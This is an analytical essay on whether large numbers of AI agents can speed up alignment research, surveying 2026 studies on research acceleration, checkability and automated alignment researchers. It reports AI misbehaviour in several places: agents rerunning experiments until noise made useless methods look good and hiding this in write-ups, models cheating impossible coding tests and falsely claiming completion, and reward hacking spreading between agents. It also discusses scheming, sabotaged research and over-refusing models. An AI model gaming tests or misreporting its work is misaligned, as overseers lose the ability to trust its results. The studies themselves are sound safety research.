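Making workers faster doesn't carry the same penalty as adding more of them, because a fast worker remembers what it has already tried. With an exponent of one half, 100 workers at normal speed produce 10 times as much as one. Ten workers at ten times the speed produce about 32 times as much, and a single worker at 100 times the speed produces 100 times as much. This is why Arbital's fifty brain copies running at 10,000 times normal speed would be so powerful. But the advantage disappears whenever the worker has to wait for something, such as a week-long training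 run, which takes just as long however fast the worker thinks.

Researchers also use up the easier ideas in a field. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a field like that, a tenfold increase in research output could produce much less than a tenfold increase in progress.

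AI companies offer the best view of AI labour at large volume. In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa (2026) argued from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone therefore make an individual Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive. Kwa works with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and later examined Anthropic from the inside. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

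So eight times the code has come with roughly twice the progress. Either of the two limits could explain this equally well. Perhaps AI made 57% of the work eight times faster and left the rest unchanged, in which case even unlimited coding speed would not raise progress above 2.3 times its original rate. Or perhaps progress grows with the cube root of the amount of code, in which case 64 times the code would mean four times the progress.

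According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) That finding counts against a hard ceiling at 2.3, and AI can also raise the ceiling by taking over more kinds of work. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who write more code and run more experiments, but warns that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these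 measures.

All of these figures concern progress in making AI more capable, the feedback loop that safety work must outpace or restrain under Carlsmith's strategy. An AI workforce that doubles the speed of both capabilities and safety work does not help safety work outpace capabilities work.

### How much work an AI can do alone

A large AI workforce still needs people to break projects into pieces, and the size of the pieces matters a great deal. METR measures how large a task a model can handle by its time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled human an hour. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons double about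 every 3.6 months. If this continued for another year, horizons would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

A manager has to split a 1,000-hour project into 1,000 pieces if a model has a one-hour time horizon, but only about 37 if the horizon is 27 hours. But a model fails half of the tasks at its horizon, so somebody has to catch the failures. If a job consists of ten such tasks in a row, an agent working without checks completes all ten about once in a thousand tries. If a test catches each failure and the agent can retry that task, the whole job takes about twenty attempts on average. An unreliable agent is therefore useful when its work is easy to check, and a long time horizon is worth much less without such checks.

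The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual human testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A possible bias that remains untested is that METR's stronger human testers took on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

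Work inside companies is also messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google reported from internal use. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. The comparison covers different kinds of tasks, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. It does suggest that anyone planning around 27-hour assignments should expect much shorter ones when the instructions are vague or success is hard to define.

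METR itself found a similar divide. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise traces the recent acceleration mostly to programming and mathematics, where developers can verify answers automatically and use them to train the next model. Developers can't automatically check whether a model has chosen a good research direction.

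People and AI working together on a well-defined task are getting faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and participants already had a number to improve, the script's run time. The same participants might gain much less on a problem where they first had to work out what to measure.

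### When checking is expensive

When output grows but the capacity to check it doesn't, human reviewers become the bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues mention worries that a flood of AI-generated material will strain peer review, and that AI will speed up the production of poor research that looks scientific. They note that these debates have so far had little data to draw on.

A reviewer who has 160 hours a month and needs four hours to judge a piece of work can judge 40 pieces. If one in ten is good, she finds four. If 400 arrive instead of 40, she still finds four. Better sorting would help her more than extra volume. If an AI filter selected work for her so that half of what she read was good, she would find 20.

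Automatic tests, the obvious solution, often measure something slightly different from what people want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined software changes that AI agents had written for a popular benchmark and that had passed all its tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, so counting passed tests would have made the agents look about twice as productive as they were.

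### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is a striking case of volume producing an extraordinary result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that the equations of fluid motion can break down, settling a question that it says had been open for roughly 90 years. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and that formal verification took another 17. The run amounts to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work for a person working 2,000 hours a year.

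The agents could produce any number of failed arguments without taking up much of people's time, because Lean can check a finished proof line by line. People only have to make sure that the formal statement describes the right problem. A large number of attempts is unusually useful here, because one success is enough and the failures can be discarded. If each agent had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63% with 10,000 agents and 95% with 30,000.

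Suppose instead that 10,000 agents each write a report on a question with no such checker, such as whether a training method will keep a future AI honest. Reading each report for one hour would take one person five years of full-time work. If ten reports are right, and expert reviewers accept all ten but also wrongly accept 1% of the others, they end up with ten right answers and about 100 wrong ones. With ten times as many agents, the reviewers would accept 100 right answers and about 1,000 wrong ones, and would be no better at telling them apart.

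It is also unclear how much the number of agents contributed to the Navier–Stokes result. Each ran on a very capable internal model, and a single success doesn't show how a smaller team of the same agents would have done. The source of the central idea is unclear too, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes the controversy around the result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents mainly supplied labour for a human idea, which is close to what modest AI promises. If OpenAI is right, they found an idea that had escaped mathematicians for decades.

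In that case the result is an example of strong optimization, not modest AI, even if a good mathematician could have written each page of the proof. A nearly perfect checker makes such optimization safe for proving a theorem, but not for producing a plan of action.

The benefit of volume for safety work will therefore vary greatly by task. Proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind resembles the Navier–Stokes case, and thousands of agents could plausibly do centuries of such work in a week. Automated alignment research includes some experiments with a clear score, but also many questions without one, where a larger workforce may mainly add to the pile of results waiting to be judged.

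## Alignment research by many AI workers

The most direct way to use modest AI for safety is to have it do alignment research. Under the usual plan, developers build an AI that does this research about as well as a good human researcher, run many copies of it, and use their findings to align the next, more capable system. That system can then take over the research and help align its own successor. The term "automated alignment researcher" refers to an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments.

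Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described the plan in 2022. He called the first such AI a minimal viable product for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest useful version of a product. In July 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, started a "superalignment" team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic, which published two experiments on the idea in 2026.

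The plan is appealing because people only have to align the first AI researcher themselves. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* compares this with humans solving the whole problem alone. An AI that matches top human experts should be no harder to align than a superintelligence. So if humans could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align the AI researcher, and they would then have a fast and very large workforce for the rest. They might also manage to align the AI researcher even if they could never align a superintelligence unaided.

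The argument shows that AI workers could solve alignment if human researchers could, but it may be that neither can. Carlsmith accepts that even unlimited research at the level of top human experts might not be enough. Relying on AI workers also adds ways to fail, such as AIs secretly sabotaging their research or holding back their best results.

Yudkowsky objected to using AI for alignment research partly because the AI would have to write AI code. Commercial models now do this routinely, and the 2026 experiments show that they can also find training methods that make other models behave better. It is less clear whether this is the kind of alignment research that matters most.

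### Which research to automate first

Carlsmith thinks that how safely AI can take over a kind of research depends largely on how well people can tell good work from bad. Some research aims to raise or lower a number, such as how often a model lies under pressure. Most laboratory science has no single number to judge it by. Biologists have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and whether an explanation fits the other data, but further experiments keep correcting them, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith calls this kind of research normal science. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the far future, people can't run an experiment or check a proof before they have to decide. They can only think and argue, and many of their disagreements are never resolved.

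This division depends on how people check an idea, not on how deep it is. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research here because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Alignment includes both empirical and conceptual work. Measuring whether a new training method reduces deception is empirical. Working out how an unbuilt system might go wrong and arguing that the evidence is good enough to justify deploying a system are both largely conceptual.

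Carlsmith would automate empirical work first, because people can check it more easily than conceptual work. Alignment researchers also have better access to their subject than most scientists, since they can look inside a model and rerun an experiment at the speed of a computer. With a large supply of empirical research, they could then test ways of checking conceptual work. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can recover them with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people spot them.

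The weak point is the step from questions with known answers to questions without them. A method that helps people find planted mistakes may not help them find a mistake that everyone involved has made, including the AI. The tests are also poor evidence if an AI deliberately behaves well during them, as Carlsmith acknowledges. He is only "cautiously optimistic" that people can build the first automated researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If they need a lot of AI help with those advances, the plan may be circular, because that help would have to come from an AI they don't have yet.

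### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The first of the two Anthropic experiments, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), studies how people can train AI systems once those systems are more capable than they are. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the AI. The small model labelled examples, often wrongly. The task was to train the larger model with these labels so that it did as well as if they had all been correct.

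The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. If the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong student would get 80% after training on correct labels, the gap is 20 percentage points. A method that uses only the teacher's labels scores 0.25 if it brings the student to 65%, and 1 if it brings the student to 80%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. They then set nine agents to work, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as giving some of the training data more weight, but otherwise decided what to try. The agents shared their findings on a forum. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method scored 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

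Most of the methods were simple, and Wen and colleagues understood and checked them in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. One method, which scored 0.75, kept the half of the training data where the teacher's labels best matched how the strong model internally groups similar examples. The researchers call this idea "alien", but a skilled person could plausibly have had it, so an AI that produces it still counts as modest.

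The comparison favoured the agents in some ways. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 110 hours, while the agents put in 800. The people also only tuned existing methods. The agents could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, so they were in effect optimizing against the test set.

Testing the methods on other tasks is a better check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result on coding. The second method the researchers tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses without any training, which were much worse for code.

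The trial on a production model went less well. The researchers applied a leading method, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. Performance rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The method needs a model that already has fairly clear preferences between answers, and on the production data they were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured these preferences too crudely. They also tried only one method, so this is weak evidence about the others. But the result fits what they saw in coding, where a method that exploited one feature of the original data and models failed once that feature was missing.

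Anthropic suggests that AI agents could make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work, by trying many more ideas. This is plausible when a training run takes less than two hours, as it did here, but much less so when one takes weeks.

### Ten failures with public tests

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues turned to ten faults that ordinary models already show, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, power seeking, social bias and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document).

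For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Four other agents had first surveyed the literature for them. Each agent proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After an automatic monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate evaluator scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability.

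Chen and colleagues then tested the top method for each fault on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. For all ten faults, the method improved on the original model. If the methods had no real effect and each had even odds of looking better, this would happen about once in a thousand times. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly held up in an audit where another AI invented new situations to provoke the faults. But on sycophancy, the best method closed only about 26% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

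The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not test their ideas and improve them, while the agents saw a score after every attempt.

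The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods were each tested on 200 questions, with an even chance of answering each question correctly, the luckiest would typically score about nine percentage points above its true level. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison of agents and people. It does show that a cheap search with feedback can beat expert judgement without feedback. At about $4 an hour in model fees, a full run with five agents costs less than $1,000, excluding chips, while a single human idea could cost $1,200.

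The winning methods lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions for all ten faults, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The evaluator did not flag these drops because, with only 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be due to chance, but drops in all ten cases are hard to explain that way, even though some of the runs started from the same model. A developer who used such a method might get a more honest model that is worse at doing what people ask, which is also an alignment problem.

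A similar trade-off appeared when twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten faults at once in a larger model. The submission with the highest safety score got more than twice as many points as the winner, but it also made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The evaluator rejected it only because the researchers had foreseen this problem and added a check for it. Refusing too much was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run.

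The choice of benchmarks mattered just as much. When agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on one benchmark they had not seen and made the model worse on another.

The last stretch of the search seems to have added little, which is encouraging for mild optimization. For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points on the leaderboard, using a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). On prompt injection, the original model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 2.5, and the winner 2.1. On deception, the middle method did as well as the winner. Choosing from the top half takes one bit of optimization, while choosing the best of 150 takes about seven, so most of the benefit may come with the first bit. With only four methods audited per fault, the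 researchers present this as an open question. Later methods also built on earlier ones, so some selection had already gone into a typical method.

A monitor that looked for cheating flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 methods in the study.

The last part of the study comes closest to the original plan, in which one system helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It could choose the training data but not the training method. After more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That version used about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

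This is impressive, but the 65% comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was optimizing for. The two models are also very close in capability, at 156 and 158 on an index from Epoch AI, and Anthropic's staff already knew how to align Opus 4.8. The plan depends on this working across larger gaps, on models nobody has aligned before and for faults nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark because they are new. Others may appear only when a model works by itself for days, which is too long for an agent to test hundreds of fixes, so alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities.

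### When all the workers have the same idea

Both Anthropic experiments measured how strongly copies of one model favour the same ideas. Wen and colleagues ran their experiment again without giving the nine agents different directions. The agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They still scored almost three times as high as the humans, but lower than the agents with assigned directions. Detailed instructions didn't prevent this clustering. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the ideas fell into the same few areas, and many that sounded good failed in practice.

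Chen and colleagues saw the same narrowing. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one approach, and for power seeking 95% used another, and the dominant literature drove the choice. They also gave each of five agents a different human idea for preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. They measured how widely the agents' methods were spread over eight families, on a scale from 0 bits (all methods in one family) to 3 bits (all eight equally common). The agents started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for agents that all shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, the spread was near 0.4 bits, which is about what you get when 92% of the methods come from one family and 8% from another.

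The agents could all see which approach was winning, and this probably encouraged them to copy it. Copying also seems to have helped them. When the researchers removed the forum in one trial on sycophancy, the best method closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%, though a single trial is weak evidence.

The two studies' results differ on whether the narrowing is harmful. In the April experiment, assigned directions clearly raised the score. In August, the agents usually made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of a run, and human ideas made no difference, whether the agents shared one or started from five. This may be because the literature already contained good approaches to the ten faults, so the agents lost little by settling on them early. The earlier methods for weak-to-strong training mostly scored around 0.2, so there was more to gain from looking elsewhere.

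Forcing agents to be original had mixed results. Chen and colleagues ran two trials in which an agent could test a method only if another model rated it as surprising enough. In the audit, the resulting method for power seeking was much safer than the one from the ordinary search, but the method for sycophancy was worse.

Narrowing research to a few approaches may matter more in a real programme than in these experiments, which tested methods on existing models. An approach that works well today may stop working on a much more capable model. If a thousand agents have all refined that approach, people will have few alternatives. A programme that assigns some agents to less promising directions would score lower in the short run but be less exposed to this risk.

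### Harder targets and open questions

The results are much weaker when the target is a finished piece of human research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. Correcting for this and for parts that broke the task's rules lowered the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

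Both models also overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look good, and their write-ups hardly mentioned the repeated runs. People therefore had to check every result, which reduced the benefit of using AI.

Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, but they still didn't match its results. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the paper's technique but gave up after several bad experiments. So the agents had trouble getting a good idea to work, as well as finding one.

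This experiment also had a clear score, so a clear score doesn't guarantee success. One difference is that its agents had to improve on a strong existing method and match a technique that had taken human researchers a whole project to develop. The agents in the Anthropic studies only had to beat the results of a week of tuning or a set of untested proposals. Chen and colleagues had also deliberately chosen models with a lot of room for improvement. Agents seem to do best when many easy gains remain and each attempt takes few resources.

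*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used reviews instead of a score. It gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked authors from the original teams to review the results as they would a conference submission. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. This is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, additional money for chips, and full internet access.

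The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the study's eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

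The agents failed mainly at deciding what to do next. They tried their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them when they didn't work, and settled for weaker claims. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. The other tested six signals inside the model, found nothing useful, and concluded that no such signal exists. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

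AI reviewers gave the agents many of the objections that the human experts raised later, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. Kirgis and colleagues note that if AI reviewers can judge research reliably, developers could use them to train better agents. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one.

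Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own answers, which they had spent months on. But the problems the reviewers described were basic, and repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. The agents did at least give up attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

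Newer models may do better, but some evidence suggests the gap has not closed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which led Epoch's capability index.

### What people supplied

| Study | Agents | How the work was judged | Human standard | Result |
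|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | One automatic score | A week of tuning existing methods | 0.97 against 0.23 |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Several benchmarks and a check on general ability | 30 ideas that nobody could refine | Agents ahead on all seven faults compared |
| Owen and Bye | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | One automatic score, with human checks | A technique from a finished paper | 15% of its gain for Sol, none for Fable 5 |
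| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Expert review | Two papers written for a top conference | Both rejected |

Claude Opus 4.8 appears twice in the table with very different results, so the difference can't simply be due to one model being smarter than another. In the study with ten faults, people had already done much of what the agents failed to do on the open-ended questions. They had chosen which faults to work on and decided what would count as an improvement. They had also read about 25 examples and 25 model answers for each benchmark before accepting it, and identified ways a method could raise the score without making the model better. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. Their experiment supports this for choosing a method, but it didn't test whether agents could choose the problems and benchmarks.

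In Carlsmith's terms, both Anthropic experiments are about making a number go up, while the two unpublished papers are normal science. His plan depends on automating normal science, because that research would show people how to check conceptual work. The successes so far are in making a number go up, which is one level below the normal science the plan needs.

They are still useful. A human researcher can turn a worry about a model into a good test and then leave agents to look for a fix at a few dollars an hour. Wen and colleagues want to use the time this saves for vaguer and riskier questions. But Amdahl's law applies here too, so if people spend 30% of a project designing and checking the tests, and agents make everything else instantaneous, the project runs only 3.3 times faster.

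To go beyond that, agents would have to help design the tests, and METR's staff found that none of the AI evaluations models designed for them were useful. Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong training will eventually help. If people could reliably train an agent to judge research better than they can, it could assess work that has no score, such as a research plan. This was one reason for choosing the problem for the April experiment. The hope depends on such methods working on the models that companies use, so the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is more important than its small size suggests.

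## When many sound results add up to a wrong conclusion

At the end of an alignment research programme, somebody has to decide whether the next AI system is safe to use. The agents in the Anthropic and Epoch AI experiments didn't have to make that decision; they only had to improve a score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that a large AI workforce could leave people confident in a false answer, even if no AI tries to sabotage the work. All four researchers are at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

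They consider the usual plan, in which people and copies of each AI system align the next one. The final product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new system.

Bowkis and colleagues ask how researchers could fail to align the next system while believing that they had succeeded. They set aside the possibility that the current system is already scheming and sabotages the research, and the possibility that the researchers find no way to align the next system and know it.

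### Tasks that people judge badly

Experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Many other tasks, such as telling whether a photograph shows a bus, have no clear test of success but are still easy to judge. A task is hard to supervise when it has no clear test and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

A safety assessment depends on at least two such tasks. One is judging how much an experiment reveals about the system people care about. Researchers cannot safely give a possibly dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, or weaker models. Another task is combining many such results into one estimate.

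Routine work also involves judgement. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the test environment, interpret what the model did and decide how to present the results. Each choice affects whether the experiment is valid.

Scientists have often made bad judgments and later corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. Being wrong for decades did no serious harm in that case, but a company that relies on an overly optimistic safety assessment might deploy a misaligned AI before anyone notices the mistake.

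Christiano partly agrees. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepts that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. But he thinks researchers can learn from failures before the attempt that matters, and he expects experiments on small models that misbehave, for example, to teach them a lot. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that somebody still has to judge whether the lessons apply to a much more capable system.

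### Why AI mistakes may be harder to catch

An AI trained on human judgements learns to produce work that people approve of, but when a task is hard to supervise, people may approve work that is incorrect. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect reviewers to miss more mistakes in AI research than in human research.

Optimization pressure can leave an AI's work with only the mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose its drafts contain 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 90. Training that penalizes every mistake they notice could remove those 90 and leave the other 10. The work would be much better, but reviewers would see no sign of the remaining mistakes. Human researchers also write for approval, so AI differs from them here only in degree.

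AI systems also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is taking a test. Such a mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it.

A third reason is that an AI may rely on arguments that no human can follow. This matters more for superintelligent systems than for modest AI, because a skilled person could have produced the modest AI's work and so can probably understand it.

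The last two reasons concern large bodies of work. Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to be wrong about the same things. They also produce so much that reviewers may feel rushed, and it becomes harder to see which results depend on others.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for these points but don't measure how much more often reviewers miss AI mistakes than human ones. They do cite developers' own figures to show that current models make serious errors. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but that may change as they give AI systems work that is harder to check.

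The damage could grow once agents also design the tests. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, human researchers devised the score. If an agent devises a score with a hidden flaw, every later study that tries to raise that score inherits the flaw.

### Ten passes and one shared flaw

The conclusion can be wrong even if every result is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next system isn't scheming. Together the papers look convincing, but if they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave and that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails.

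Suppose, for illustration, that a safe system always passes a certain kind of test and an unsafe one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, an unsafe system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten in a row. Ten passes therefore favour safety by 1,024 to 1, and someone who began with even odds should put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets everything pass. The probability that an unsafe system passes all ten is then 0.05 from the flaw plus 0.95/1,024 from luck, or about 0.051. Ten passes are therefore only about 20 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. The chance that the system is unsafe is nearly 5%, about 50 times as high as it was without the possibility of a shared flaw.

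| Tests passed | Odds favouring safety if independent | Odds with a 5% chance of a shared flaw | Chance the system is unsafe, allowing for the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 to 1 | about 13 to 1 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | about 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ to 1 | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 10, in two groups of five with unrelated flaws | 1,024 to 1 | about 157 to 1 | 0.6% |

Ninety extra tests of the same kind add almost no information, because the odds can't exceed 20 to 1 however many tests the system passes. Splitting the original ten into two groups that use different methods, each with its own 5% chance of a flaw, makes them about eight times as informative. This is a problem for modest AI, which makes more tests of the same kind very easy to run but doesn't necessarily provide a different kind.

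Researchers could look for the flaw by running the tests on a model they have deliberately made unsafe. If the tests work, that model will almost certainly fail at least one. But the tests might catch a model that people trained to misbehave and miss one that learned to misbehave by itself. Somebody has to judge how similar the two models are, which is again a hard-to-supervise task.

In practice nobody knows that the chance of a shared flaw is 5%, and the connections between results can be hard to find. Suppose each of three results is wrong half the time, and learning that one is wrong doesn't change the odds that either of the others is wrong. All three can still be wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were fully independent, and comparing the results in pairs would not reveal this.

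The connections can also change suddenly. If the next system learns to influence its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

Engineers who must argue that a complex system is safe face a similar problem. One proposal from their field is to draw a network showing how the pieces of evidence depend on one another, which should help with assumptions that somebody has noticed. People could also base the assessment on a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to trace, but if an agent picks the papers, people have to trust its choice.

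### Faults that spread between AI workers

Copies of one model tend to settle on the same ideas, as both Anthropic experiments found. They can also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to write code just to get past a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

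Vaid then let teams of agents read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

If ten agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, all ten would cheat about three times in a trillion. But if one has already cheated and each of the other nine copies it with 94% probability, all ten cheat 57% of the time. Anyone who treated their ten submissions as separate pieces of evidence would greatly underestimate the chance that all ten cheated.

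Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.

Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agents cheated. In a separate experiment, however, cheating did carry over to a new problem within the same conversation. The cheating rate on the new problem was 70% after exposure to an accepted cheat and 32% without it.

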